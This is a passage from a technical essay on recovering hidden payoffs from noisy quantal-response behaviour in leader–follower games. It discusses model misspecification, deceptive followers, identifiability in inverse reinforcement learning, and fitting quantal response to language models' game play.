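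In the small game, the leader could estimate the payoffs from the rounds in which she played pure strategies and hold back 100 rounds of an even mixture, in which the follower chose his three actions 42, 42 and 16 times. The usual score is the average of −ln(predicted probability) over the held-back rounds, and lower is better. The estimated payoffs score 1.0225, the true payoffs 1.0220, and a uniform guess 1.0986. A bad score would have meant that she had too little data or the wrong model.

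A good score is weaker evidence because it can't confirm the row constants or the scale, and it barely depends on actions the follower almost never takes. Skalse and colleagues' objection to test data also applies to the leader. The commitment she finally chooses may be unlike any she has tried, so she should play it for a while and compare the responses with her forecast before relying on it.

She can gauge sampling error by splitting the rounds at random into two halves, estimating the payoffs from each, and computing the logit distance between the two estimates. Each half is noisier than the full sample, so this distance is about twice the sampling error of the full estimate. The comparison can't detect errors that both halves share, such as those caused by a wrong λ.

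An experimenter can pay participants a known amount for each combination of actions, as in the experiments with eight gates, and use those payments in place of V. If the recovered payoffs differ from the payments, however, it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the participants cared about something besides the money.

Inducing a change in payoffs is easier than inducing all of them. The known payment used earlier to measure λ can instead test the recovered payoffs, provided that λ is measured another way. Otherwise the test would succeed automatically. If the follower receives an extra 0.1 for action 2, the recovered payoff for that action, relative to action 1, should rise by 0.1. After 1,000 rounds with the payment and 1,000 without it, the standard error of this rise would be about 0.026.

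Finally, the leader can check whether the estimates distinguish one follower from another. Nyanhongo and colleagues inferred reward functions from the behaviour of various agents and used the distances between them to classify which agent each came from. Their distance measure worked better for this than earlier ones, with rewards from the same agent scored as more similar and rewards from different agents as less similar. A leader could do the same by estimating the payoffs of several followers more than once each. If two estimates for one shopper differ as much as estimates for two different shoppers, they contain little information about what any of the shoppers wants.

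## When the follower does not choose by the logit rule

PURE returns a payoff matrix even if the follower doesn't use the logit rule, but the model is then misspecified, and more rounds make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. When the leader plays more than m strategies, the likelihood programme selects the payoffs whose predictions are closest to the follower's behaviour on average over those strategies, so two leaders who try different strategies can recover different payoffs from the same follower.

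### Noise of a different shape

The logit rule follows from Gumbel errors. Suppose that the follower's errors are normally distributed instead, with the same variance. For two actions and λ = 10, a leader who applies the logit formula to perfect data gets these results:

| True payoff gap | How often he takes the worse action | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 4.9% | 0.30 |
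| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.0005% | 1.22 |

The estimates are good as long as the follower plays both actions fairly often. Very large errors are rarer under the normal distribution, so the follower chooses a much worse action less often than the logit rule predicts, and the leader overestimates large payoff gaps. She can detect this by mixing her actions, because with normal errors the log-odds get steeper as q, the probability of her action 1, moves away from the point where the follower's two actions tie. Under the logit rule, they are a straight line in q.

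Errors may also grow with the stakes. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which choices became no less noisy as payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. A power law, which makes each option's probability proportional to its payoff raised to a fixed power, fitted those choices better.

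In the small game, the follower's payoffs against leader action 1 are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, each half the one before. Under a power law, the follower's log-odds of choosing action 1 over action 2 equal those of choosing action 2 over action 3. A leader who assumes the logit rule would therefore report two equal payoff gaps, when the true gaps are 0.4 and 0.2. Paying the follower the same extra amount for every action would reveal the error, because it makes a power-law follower's choices more even.

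If some actions have noisier payoffs than others, the leader can even get the ranking of the follower's payoffs wrong. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3, where the errors have a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The follower takes the worst option about 26% of the time (Goeree and colleagues say about half) and almost never takes the middle one. A leader using the logit formula would therefore rank the middle option last by a wide margin.

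### What the leader can learn without the formula

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response with flexible errors can fit any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some probability. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, provided that their distributions may differ, or if the distributions must be identical but the errors may be correlated.

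Goeree and colleagues illustrate the result with two options worth 1 and 2. The second has no error, while the first has an error of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The follower takes the worse option 90% of the time, because it then appears to be worth 3.

Haile and colleagues wrote about games in which all players choose noisily, but their proof also covers one person choosing alone. They conclude that if any payoffs are compatible with any behaviour, behaviour in a single game contains no information about hidden payoffs. This matters more here than in most experiments, where the payoffs are known. The leader learned from the frequencies 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 only by combining them with an assumption about the errors.

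Goeree and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to an earlier draft of this argument. They agree with the mathematics but regard the rigged errors as senseless, and propose four axioms for a "regular" quantal response:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising an action's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- Actions with higher payoffs have higher probabilities.

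The last axiom, monotonicity, rules out the rigged example. The axioms can be restrictive even without a formula. In one version of matching pennies, where one player earns 9 instead of 1 for one outcome, they exclude five sixths of all possible combinations of behaviour. Goeree and colleagues say they know of no systematic evidence that people violate monotonicity.

A leader who trusts only these axioms can still learn from ties, since equally frequent actions must have equal payoffs. In the small game, the follower takes actions 1 and 2 equally often at q = 1/2, and actions 1 and 3 equally often at q = 1/4. The first tie shows that the payoff gap between actions 1 and 2 has the same size in both rows, with opposite signs. The second tie shows that the gap between actions 1 and 3 is three times as large in the first row as in the second. Because action 2 is more common than action 3 at every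 q, the first-row gap between actions 1 and 3 must be between one and three times the gap between actions 1 and 2, and the true ratio is 1.5. A perfectly rational follower would have revealed only the first tie.

The leader can use known payments to finish recovering the follower's payoffs. Suppose that the leader plays action 1 and raises a payment for the follower's action 2 until he takes actions 1 and 2 equally often. The payment at that point, 0.4, equals the gap between his payoffs from the two actions, whatever the shape of the noise or the value of λ. This takes a separate search for each gap, but it is the most robust method available to a leader who can pay.

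### Testing quantal response across games

Haile and colleagues object that the axioms restrict how behaviour changes between games only if the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change, an assumption they call invariance. Experimenters often don't impose it, and estimate a new λ for each version of a game. A formal test on auction data rejected a single fixed distribution, and in other studies the best-fitting distribution changed with the size of the payoffs or the players' experience.

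The leader relies on invariance whenever she combines rows. Suppose the follower is more careful against leader action 2, with λ = 10 there and λ = 5 against leader action 1. If the leader assumes λ = 5 throughout, she estimates every gap in the second row at twice its true size, which shifts the estimated switching point from q = 1/2 to q = 2/3.

Assuming invariance, Haile and colleagues derive tests that don't require a particular choice formula. One uses changes in payoffs. If the leader pays 0.2 for the follower's action 3 and 0.1 for action 2, neither the share of action 3 nor the combined share of actions 2 and 3 can fall. The share of action 2 alone may rise or fall. The leader can run this test without knowing V because she knows the payments.

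Another test is to remove some of the follower's actions. If a shop withdraws a product, no remaining product should lose buyers. Further conditions apply when the shop withdraws several products at once. Haile and colleagues take these from Jean-Claude Falmagne, who proved that choices satisfy all the conditions if and only if some payoffs with random errors can explain them.

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) uses a related condition called cyclic monotonicity. For two games with the same actions, it requires that

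$$\sum_j (y_j-y'_j)(\pi_j-\pi'_j)\ge 0$$

so probability must on balance move towards the actions whose payoffs rose. Going from leader action 2 to leader action 1 in the small game, the sum is 0.60, so the logit follower passes. In laboratory games of matching pennies, the test rejected quantal response for the pooled data but not for over half of the individual players. Goeree, Holt and colleagues, in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, have since proposed a version of quantal response that predicts a set of possible outcomes and doesn't require choosing a formula.

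### Similar actions

A follower can pass all of these tests and still not choose by the logit rule. A sharper test is to remove an action and see whether the odds between the remaining actions change. Under the logit rule these odds cannot change, because the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on their own payoffs. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is implausible when some actions are nearly identical.

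Suppose the shop in the small game sells product 2 in a red box and a blue box, and shoppers don't care about the colour. The logit rule treats the boxes as separate products with separate errors. Against leader action 1, it predicts that adding the second box will raise product 2's total share from 11.4% to 20.5% and lower product 1's from 84.4% to 75.7%. Real shoppers would more likely keep buying product 2 at the old rate and split evenly between the boxes, so each box would have a 5.7% share.

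A leader who estimates payoffs from those sales would undervalue each box by ln(2)/λ, or 0.14, and place it 0.54 below product 1 instead of 0.40. With k copies the error is ln(k)/λ. A ranger service has the same problem when it divides its map into cells. If poachers choose among valleys, dividing one valley into four cells and leaving another whole lowers the recovered payoff of each of the four cells by ln(4)/λ.

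As long as the copies are perfect and the list of actions stays the same, this error doesn't affect predictions, because it is the same in every row. It becomes harmful when the leader compares the values themselves or changes the list. If the shop stopped selling the blue box, the leader would predict a share of about 6% for product 2, but all of the blue box's buyers would actually switch to the red box.

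The simplest remedy is to merge actions that the follower regards as the same. When actions are similar but not identical, a nested logit model groups them and lets their errors be correlated. The leader must then choose the groups and estimate the strength of the correlation within each.

### Mixed populations

A leader who pools the choices of many followers faces a bigger problem. Suppose that half of them get 0.6 more from action 1 than from action 2, the other half get 0.6 less, and all have λ = 5. The first group takes action 1 in 95.3% of rounds and the second in 4.7%. The pooled choices are evenly split, so the leader recovers a payoff gap of zero and would conclude that her followers are indifferent, although each has a strong preference.

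When the groups differ in size, the recovered payoff gap matches neither group's gap nor the average. If 70% of followers have a gap of 0.6 and 30% have a gap of −0.6, the pooled share of action 1 is 68% and the recovered gap is 0.15, whereas the average gap is 0.24.

The error also affects her forecasts. Suppose she pays 0.6 for action 2 in the evenly divided population. She expects the share of followers choosing it to rise from 50% to 95%, but it reaches only 75%, because the payment makes half of the followers indifferent and the rest already preferred action 2. If she used a small payment to estimate λ, she would get about 0.9 instead of 5, so she could mistake disagreement among careful followers for carelessness.

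Differences in λ alone also distort the recovered payoffs. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, studies players who follow the logit rule but differ in λ, which measures how strongly they respond to payoffs. Suppose all followers have a payoff gap of 0.6 between two actions, but half have λ = 2 and half have λ = 10. Together they choose the better action 88% of the time. A leader who used the average λ of 6 would recover a gap of 0.34.

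The leader can detect the mixture by observing the same followers more than once. In the evenly divided population, 91% would make the same choice twice in a row, compared with half if all followers were indifferent. Without records of who chose what, the leader can vary the payments and observe the pooled share, which rises in two steps, one for each group, with a flatter stretch between them, instead of in a single S-shaped curve.

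The standard remedy is mixed logit, which averages the logit rule over a distribution of payoff matrices:

$$y_j(x)=\sum_c w_c\,\frac{\exp(\lambda\,\pi_j(x;V_c))}{\sum_k \exp(\lambda\,\pi_k(x;V_c))}$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of followers with payoffs $V_c$. An integral replaces the sum if payoffs vary continuously. The pooled choices no longer have to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, because when an action is removed, the followers who chose it move to whatever their group likes next best.

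With this flexibility, the likelihood is no longer convex, so a search can stop at a false optimum. The leader also needs more varied data. If she sees only one choice per person under a single strategy, she can't distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from one indifferent group. Observing several choices by each person helps most, because the same payoffs must explain all of them.

A flexible model can also do worse when data are scarce. In the poaching experiments of Kar and colleagues, one version of SUQR allowed for mixed populations by fitting a separate set of weights to each attack. It gave the defender the worst results of any model in the two parks where they tried it.

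### Followers who misjudge probabilities or learn from experience

Kar and colleagues recruited people online to play poachers in five rounds over a couple of weeks. Players saw a heat map of how likely rangers were to be in each of the 25 cells, along with the reward and penalty for each cell. The researchers used four layouts of 96 animals. They recruited a new group of 42 to 49 people for each model, and about 38 per group finished on average. The first round used a cautious patrol strategy, and each later round used patrols that the model computed from the earlier attacks. The tests took 46 weeks in total.

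The S-shaped curve that corrected the sign of the coverage weight has the form

$$f(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With one pair of fitted values, δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, players treated a 10% chance of meeting a ranger as 3% and an 80% chance as 92%. Prospect theory predicts the opposite pattern, in which people overweight small probabilities. A defender who raised coverage from 0 to 10% and assumed that players perceived it accurately would estimate a guard's effect at only a third of its true size.

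PURE recovers the right payoffs despite this error, because the curve leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. But those payoffs give wrong predictions for mixed strategies unless the leader also knows the curve. Testing a few mixed strategies would show the problem, because the log-odds would follow the curve instead of a straight line.

After a successful attack, 75.2% of players chose a cell with similar coverage, animal density, penalty and distance from the start in the next round, compared with 52.45% after a failure. The difference is statistically significant, but learning may not explain all of it. Players who prefer lightly guarded cells succeed more often, and may return to such cells because they still prefer them.

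If followers do learn this way, the leader mistakes their good luck for high payoffs and overestimates how much she knows. Suppose a poacher has two equally good targets, each guarded half the time, and returns to his last target with the probabilities above. His choices come in runs, so 100 rounds give her only as much information as about 57 independent ones. Under the logit rule, his next choice doesn't depend on his last result as long as her strategy stays the same. She can check this directly if she can track individuals.

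Kar and colleagues built this adaptation into a model called SHARP, which scores each kind of cell by successful attacks minus failed ones, divided by all attacks on it. Higher scores make cells more attractive. In their worked example, a perfect record after the first round roughly triples the odds that the poacher attacks a cell. The adjustment starts small and grows over the rounds, because early data cover few kinds of cell.

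SHARP gave the defender better results than the other models in every round after the first. In the park where SUQR with S-shaped weighting had done badly in the second round, her average payoff with SHARP was −0.1, slightly better than with the cautious strategy. The experiment shows that modelling adaptation improves patrols, but it doesn't test whether such modelling helps recover unknown payoffs, because Kar and colleagues knew the rewards and penalties and estimated only how players weighed them.

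A follower who learns only from past rewards may respond to the leader's past strategies more than to her current one. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies followers who favour actions that have given high rewards or that they have rarely tried. A leader can first reward one action to raise its average reward, then switch to a strategy that exploits the follower's habit. In a certain class of games, this gives her a higher payoff than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The same effect can mislead a leader who wants to recover the follower's payoffs, because her earlier strategies can influence the responses to later ones.

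### Followers who mislead the leader

The departures so far are accidental, but a follower who knows that the leader is learning may distort his choices deliberately. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example with two conservation areas, one patrol and two equally likely types of poacher. These are the payoffs:

| | Attack on area 1 | Attack on area 2 |
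|---|---|---|
| Defender, guarding area 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Defender, guarding area 2 | −1 | 0.99 |
| Type A, area 1 guarded | −1 | 1/3 |
| Type A, area 2 guarded | 3 | −1 |
| Type B, area 1 guarded | −1 | 1 |
| Type B, area 2 guarded | 1 | −1 |

The defender guards area 1 with probability 3/4 against an honest type A. Attacking either area then gives him an average payoff of 0, and he breaks the tie in her favour by attacking area 1, which gives her 0.5. Against type B, she guards each area half the time and gets 0. Type A therefore does better by behaving like type B from the start. The defender then guards each area half the time, and he attacks area 1 for an average payoff of 1, while she gets 0 instead of 0.5.

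No test of fit can detect the imitation, because he behaves exactly as a real type B would. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to a follower who can imitate any payoff matrix, and proves that he can compute the best one to imitate in polynomial time. He can induce any outcome that appears to give the leader at least her maximin payoff, the amount she can guarantee herself whatever he does. If he instead made up his response to each of her strategies separately, the responses might not fit any payoff matrix, which could give him away.

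In their example, the leader earns 1 if both players choose their first action and 0 otherwise. The follower's first action pays him 1 when she plays her second action and 0 when she plays her first, while his second action always pays α. When α is 0.1, an honest follower takes his first action as long as she plays hers with probability at most 0.9, so she plays it with probability 0.9 and he gets 0.1. If he exaggerates the value of his second action by acting as though α were 0.9, she plays her first action with probability only 0.1. He then gets 0.9, and her payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

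Both papers assume that the leader learns from best responses. A leader who learns from frequencies is no safer from deception, because PURE fits any frequencies exactly. In the earlier version of the small game, the leader earns something only when the follower takes action 1 (0.5 from her action 1 and 1 from her action 2). She plans for a follower who will best-respond once she has learned his payoffs. If she learns the true ones, she commits to q = 1/2 and he gets 0.45 per round. He would prefer a higher q, so during her queries he imitates a logit follower with payoffs of (0.45, 0.4, 0.2) against her action 1 and (0.05, 0.5, 0.3) against her action 2. She then believes that he switches to action 1 at q = 0.9, and commits to that q. His payoff rises to 0.73, and hers drops from 0.75 to 0.55.

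Faking lowers the follower's payoff while the leader is learning, because he has to take worse actions. Over 100 rounds of each leader action, he loses about 16 in total compared with honest logit play. He gains 0.28 in every later round, so he recovers the loss in fewer than 60 rounds. A long learning phase followed by a short period of use would make deception unprofitable, but the leader wants to learn quickly and use what she learns for a long time.

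In security games, *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) finds that a manipulative attacker can leave the defender with nothing better than her maximin strategy, which she could have computed without observing him. Once she has committed to it, he may gain even more by acting on his true payoffs.

Gan and colleagues propose that the leader announce a policy in advance, stating what she will play against each type she might identify. In the poaching example, the defender keeps the same two patrol strategies but shifts the one for type B very slightly towards area 1, so that a real type B attacks area 2. A type A who wants to keep pretending to be type B must then attack area 2 as well, which gives him a payoff of −1/3, so he prefers to be honest. The defender's average payoff is 0.2475, compared with 0 if she ignores deception or plays the best single strategy against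 both types.

Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, even approximating the best defensive policy is intractable unless P = NP. It becomes tractable if the leader may randomise over strategies for each type and requires the policy to make honesty optimal. The leader also needs a list of possible types and their probabilities, which a leader starting from an unknown V doesn't have. Deception doesn't always hurt the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to value cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and both end up better off than if the follower had been honest.

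The danger that a follower will choose against his own preferences to skew the leader's estimates is greatest with one powerful follower who expects to meet the leader many times. A single shopper among thousands barely affects the estimates, so he has little reason to give up the product he wants.

### The claim of robustness

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, both in the published paper and in its appendix, every simulated follower obeys the logit rule with the λ that the leader was given. The experiments therefore do not test robustness "beyond the strict quantal response model", although the abstract says they suggest it.

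Wu and colleagues come closest to testing a follower who does not choose by the logit rule when they test PURE-Exp with high values of λ, but a nearly rational logit follower still obeys that rule. Elsewhere in the paper they claim less, saying only that they expect suboptimal choices to be informative under many models like prospect theory and cognitive hierarchy (in which players reason to different depths). They leave extensions to other models for future work.

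A weak form of that expectation is reasonable, because ties and payments reveal payoffs under any regular quantal response. But this doesn't imply that PURE, which uses the logit formula, would recover the correct payoffs. More recent work hasn't resolved the question, because *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* and Liao and colleagues also assume the logit rule.

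A direct test would take little effort. One could simulate followers with normal errors, duplicated actions, mixed payoffs or a memory of past success, run PURE on their choices, and report the logit distance as the number of rounds grows. The distance would shrink towards zero for logit followers but generally level off above zero for the others, and that level would measure how robust the method is to each departure from the logit rule.

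## Reading an agent's objectives from the recovered payoffs

Suppose that the follower does use the logit rule, and that the leader has recovered the payoff differences in every row exactly. She might want them to predict his responses in the game they are already playing, to predict his responses after the game has changed, or to learn what he wants so that she can give it to him. The log-odds are enough for the game they are already playing. For anything else, she may need facts that his choices don't contain:

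| What the leader wants to know | What she needs |
|---|---|
| His response to a new mixture of her present actions | The log-odds in each row |
| His response after one of his actions disappears | The same, if the logit rule holds |
| His response to a known payment for one of his actions | Also λ |
| His response once he can influence what she plays next | Also the row constants and how much he values the future |
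| Which of her actions he would prefer | Also the row constants |
| Whether he cares more than another follower does | A payoff scale common to both |

### Predicting him in a changed game

A leader with the wrong λ can still predict the follower in the current game, but not once she adds a known payment. Suppose again that she assumes λ = 10 when the true value is 5, so the payoff gaps she recovers are half their true size. She plays action 1 and offers the follower 0.4 for choosing action 2. The payment makes his actions 1 and 2 equally attractive, and he takes each in 49% of rounds. But she predicts that he will take action 2 in 88% of rounds, because she multiplies the correct payment by a λ that is twice the true value.

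A change in the size of the stakes raises a similar problem. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) starts from the usual λ range of 4 to 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. The values in its setting are around 0.005 dollars, so it divides by 0.005 to get a range of 800 to 3,200, and uses 1,000. This assumes that people are proportionally as careful about half a cent as experimental subjects were about their winnings. If λ per dollar stayed the same, choices over half a cent would be almost random.

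New leader actions are harder still, because the existing rows contain no information about a new row unless the payoffs share some structure, as they do in security games.

### What the follower would like the leader to do

In the small game, the follower gets 0.73 on average when the leader plays action 1 and 0.42 when she plays action 2, so he prefers that she play action 1. If we add 0.5 to every payoff in the second row, making it (0.6, 1, 0.8), he gets 0.92 on average when she plays action 2 and prefers that action instead. But he behaves identically in both games, whatever she commits to.

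Even if we know that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the follower's average payoff could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.93 against leader action 1, and from 0.32 to 0.92 against leader action 2.

A leader who wants to help the follower controls only her own action, and the data don't show which of her actions he prefers. Wu and colleagues expect recovered payoffs to improve our understanding of followers' motives, and mention a policymaker who sees how markets react to announcements without knowing why. The payoffs could show what traders want to do once a policy is in place, but not which policy they wanted.

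A normalised matrix can hide this gap because it looks complete. Setting the follower's payoff from his action 3 to zero in both rows makes him appear to prefer leader action 1 by 0.41, but setting his payoff from action 1 to zero instead makes him appear to prefer leader action 2 by 0.39. A reference action gives the right answer only if it is worth the same to him in both rows.

The most direct remedy is for the leader to ask the follower, before some rounds, which action she should play, and then play it. If he also applies the logit rule with λ = 5 to this choice, he will pick action 1 in 78% of those rounds under the true payoffs and in 22% under the payoffs with the raised second row. If the leader had more actions, enough of these choices would determine all the row constants relative to one another.

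The leader could also let the follower pay for the action he faces. He would give up about 0.25 per round to face action 1 under the true payoffs, and about the same to face action 2 under the payoffs with the raised row. This payment must depend only on her action, unlike the payments used to measure λ, which rewarded particular responses.

These figures count the entropy as part of what he values, on the assumption that his randomness reflects a taste for variety. If it comes from mistakes that he foresees, he should compare his average payoffs instead. He would then pick action 1 in 83% of rounds and give up as much as 0.31 for it. The distinction matters more if she could choose his response for him. When she plays action 1, always choosing action 1 for him would make him 0.071 better off if his other choices were mistakes, but 0.034 worse off if he likes variety.

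### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour across a series of states. It often assumes that the agent follows the logit rule, using each action's total value instead of its immediate payoff, as the farsighted follower does. Part of its appeal is that the inferred rewards can be used to predict behaviour in new conditions. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns of behaviour estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the change.

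Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what such an agent's behaviour reveals when λ is known. Choose any number v(s) for each state s. There is then exactly one reward function that makes these numbers the values of the states and also produces the observed choice probabilities y:

$$r(s,a)=\frac1\lambda\ln y(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0, the last term disappears, leaving the logarithm of each choice probability plus one free constant per state. This is the myopic follower's payoff matrix with its row constants.

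Noise in an agent's choices helps identify its rewards, as it does in a leader-follower game, but still leaves one free number per state. Observing behaviour in a second environment can often remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors or transition probabilities determines those rewards up to a single constant, if their situations differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) expresses this requirement as an easily checked condition on the rank of a matrix. The condition held for all 100 of the paper's randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions.

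The two-day game from earlier works the same way. The leader's promise to switch to action 2 tomorrow if the follower takes action 3 today raises the log-odds of the follower choosing action 1 over action 3 by 1.26. Facing the leader's action 1 tomorrow must therefore be worth 0.25 more to the follower than facing the leader's action 2. The recovered matrix, which sets the follower's payoff from action 3 to zero in every row, would imply a difference of 0.35. So the follower's action 3 must be worth 0.1 less to him in the first row than in the second, which matches the true payoffs. Only one constant for the whole matrix remains unknown.

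This worked because his choice affected what the leader did next. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state changes independently of the agent, as the weather does, no number of environments can identify the rewards, even up to a constant. For a myopic follower, the action of a leader who has committed to a mixture is also independent of what he does. He never acts to influence which of her actions he faces, so more queries of the same kind can't reveal which he prefers.

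Recovered payoffs can still predict behaviour in new settings even when they are wrong. In one of Rolland and colleagues' simulations, agents crossed a grid while the wind pushed them about. After four agents had faced four different wind patterns, the recovered rewards were still wrong, but they led to optimal behaviour under new wind patterns. The condition is that watching an agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the rewards. A myopic follower meets this condition in any game that has the same rows and in which he still can't influence the leader. He generally doesn't meet it once he can influence the leader.

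Assuming a specific form for the reward can also make it identifiable. In a model of a firm's investment, productivity varied independently of the firm's decisions, so the reward was not identifiable in general. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly.

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods avoid the problem by assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that the popular maximum-entropy approach implicitly treats the agent as myopic, which is the same mistake that inflated the estimated gap in the two-day game.

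Learning from pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options, uses the logit rule with two actions, known in this setting as the Bradley–Terry model. *Actions Speak What You Want* relates its estimation method to this literature. Payoff differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so n − 1 pairs can place n options on one scale if they connect all the options. If the follower only compares responses to the same leader action, each row keeps its own undetermined constant. A single comparison across rows would link them. Offered a choice between the outcome where both players choose action 1 (worth 0.8) and the one where both choose action 2 (worth 0.5), the follower would pick the first 82% of the time, but only 27% of the time with the raised second row.

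### Separating goals from errors

Everything so far assumes that the follower takes better actions more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the agent's biases. Even an observer who knows the behaviour perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

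The agent might have no preferences and act purely out of habit. He might want exactly what he does at every moment and never make a mistake, or he might want the opposite and get everything wrong. The small game has a version of the last case because only the product λV affects the choices. Payoffs V with λ = 5 produce the same behaviour as payoffs −V with λ = −5, where a negative λ describes someone who takes worse actions more often than better ones.

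Watching the agent in more environments may not help. A machine that tried to serve the agent could also do badly whatever policy it followed, because for every policy there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward:

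1. A short program can compute the behaviour from any planner and reward that fit it, by applying one to the other. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The three strange explanations need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little code. A reasonable reward function and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
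4. The explanation that people would accept as reasonable must also specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. It is therefore probably more complicated than the strange ones.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person.

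People face the same problem when they judge what others want and where others go wrong, yet they make these judgements constantly and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few of these assumptions, plus enough data, would be enough to infer an agent's objectives.

Under the weak assumption of monotonicity, the axiom that better actions have higher probabilities, the leader can rule out a follower with no preferences, since he would have to choose uniformly, and one who wants the opposite of what he does. A known payment can also fix the sign of λ, provided that the follower wants the money. Neither assumption lets her distinguish a consistent bias from a preference. If a shopper tends to buy whatever the shop lists first, the leader will recover a high payoff for the first product.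 She could detect this bias by changing the order, but only if she assumes that he doesn't care about the order itself.

Others have tried to build better planners. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes adding known biases to the model of behaviour by hand from learning the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one attempt to learn it promising. That attempt adapts to an agent who errs systematically, but it relies on noisy rationality as a starting assumption. Another idea is to treat apparent errors as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

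### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a leader who uses the logit rule as an approximation has no general guarantee that a small error in the rule will cause only a small error in the payoffs. They are concerned with learning what someone wants rather than with imitation, where a wrong reward function is good enough if it helps to reproduce the behaviour. They measure errors with a STARC distance, scaled here to run from 0 to 1.

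Their first result is that under any rule in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards, including the logit rule, some very different reward functions produce almost the same behaviour. For example, a follower with λ = 5 who prefers action 1 to action 2 by 0.01 chooses action 1 in 51.2% of rounds, while one who prefers action 2 by 0.01 chooses action 1 in 48.8%. An error of 2.5 percentage points in the assumed rule is enough to mistake one follower for the other, yet the STARC distance between their reward functions is the maximum possible because their preferences are opposite. The practical harm here is small, since a leader who got the preference backwards would reduce the follower's payoff by only 0.01 per round.

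If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the recovered and true reward functions. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two functions, after removing the parts that can't affect how they rank policies.

These are also worst cases. If the follower's discount factor in the two-day game is 0.9 and the leader assumes it is 1, but she otherwise knows what tomorrow is worth to him, she would estimate today's gap between actions 1 and 3 as 0.575 instead of 0.6. Large relative errors arise when most of an agent's reward consists of terms that cancel under the correct discount factor. Under a slightly wrong one, they don't fully cancel, and what remains can outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some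 of these cases.

A wrong λ causes no error as measured by STARC, because it only rescales the rewards and STARC ignores scale. But a leader who wants to predict how the follower would respond to a payment needs the correct scale.

### Quantal response in language models

Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of study because a researcher can ask them the same question thousands of times. Three studies from 2026 fit quantal-response models to language models' play. They take the payoffs as given, rather than recovering them, and estimate how sharply choices follow the payoffs or how well the quantal-response rule fits.

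Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, estimated λ for five models in a bluffing game, with values from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. These values aren't comparable with the 4 to 16 for people, because the payoffs were on a different scale. They also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. For a one-word answer, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and therefore the fitted λ.

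The fitted values explained little of the models' behaviour. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten, yet the best-fitting λ was zero, which would mean they chose at random. The payoffs assumed in the estimation mostly favoured defection, so no positive λ could explain so much cooperation. This suggests that the assumed payoffs were wrong.

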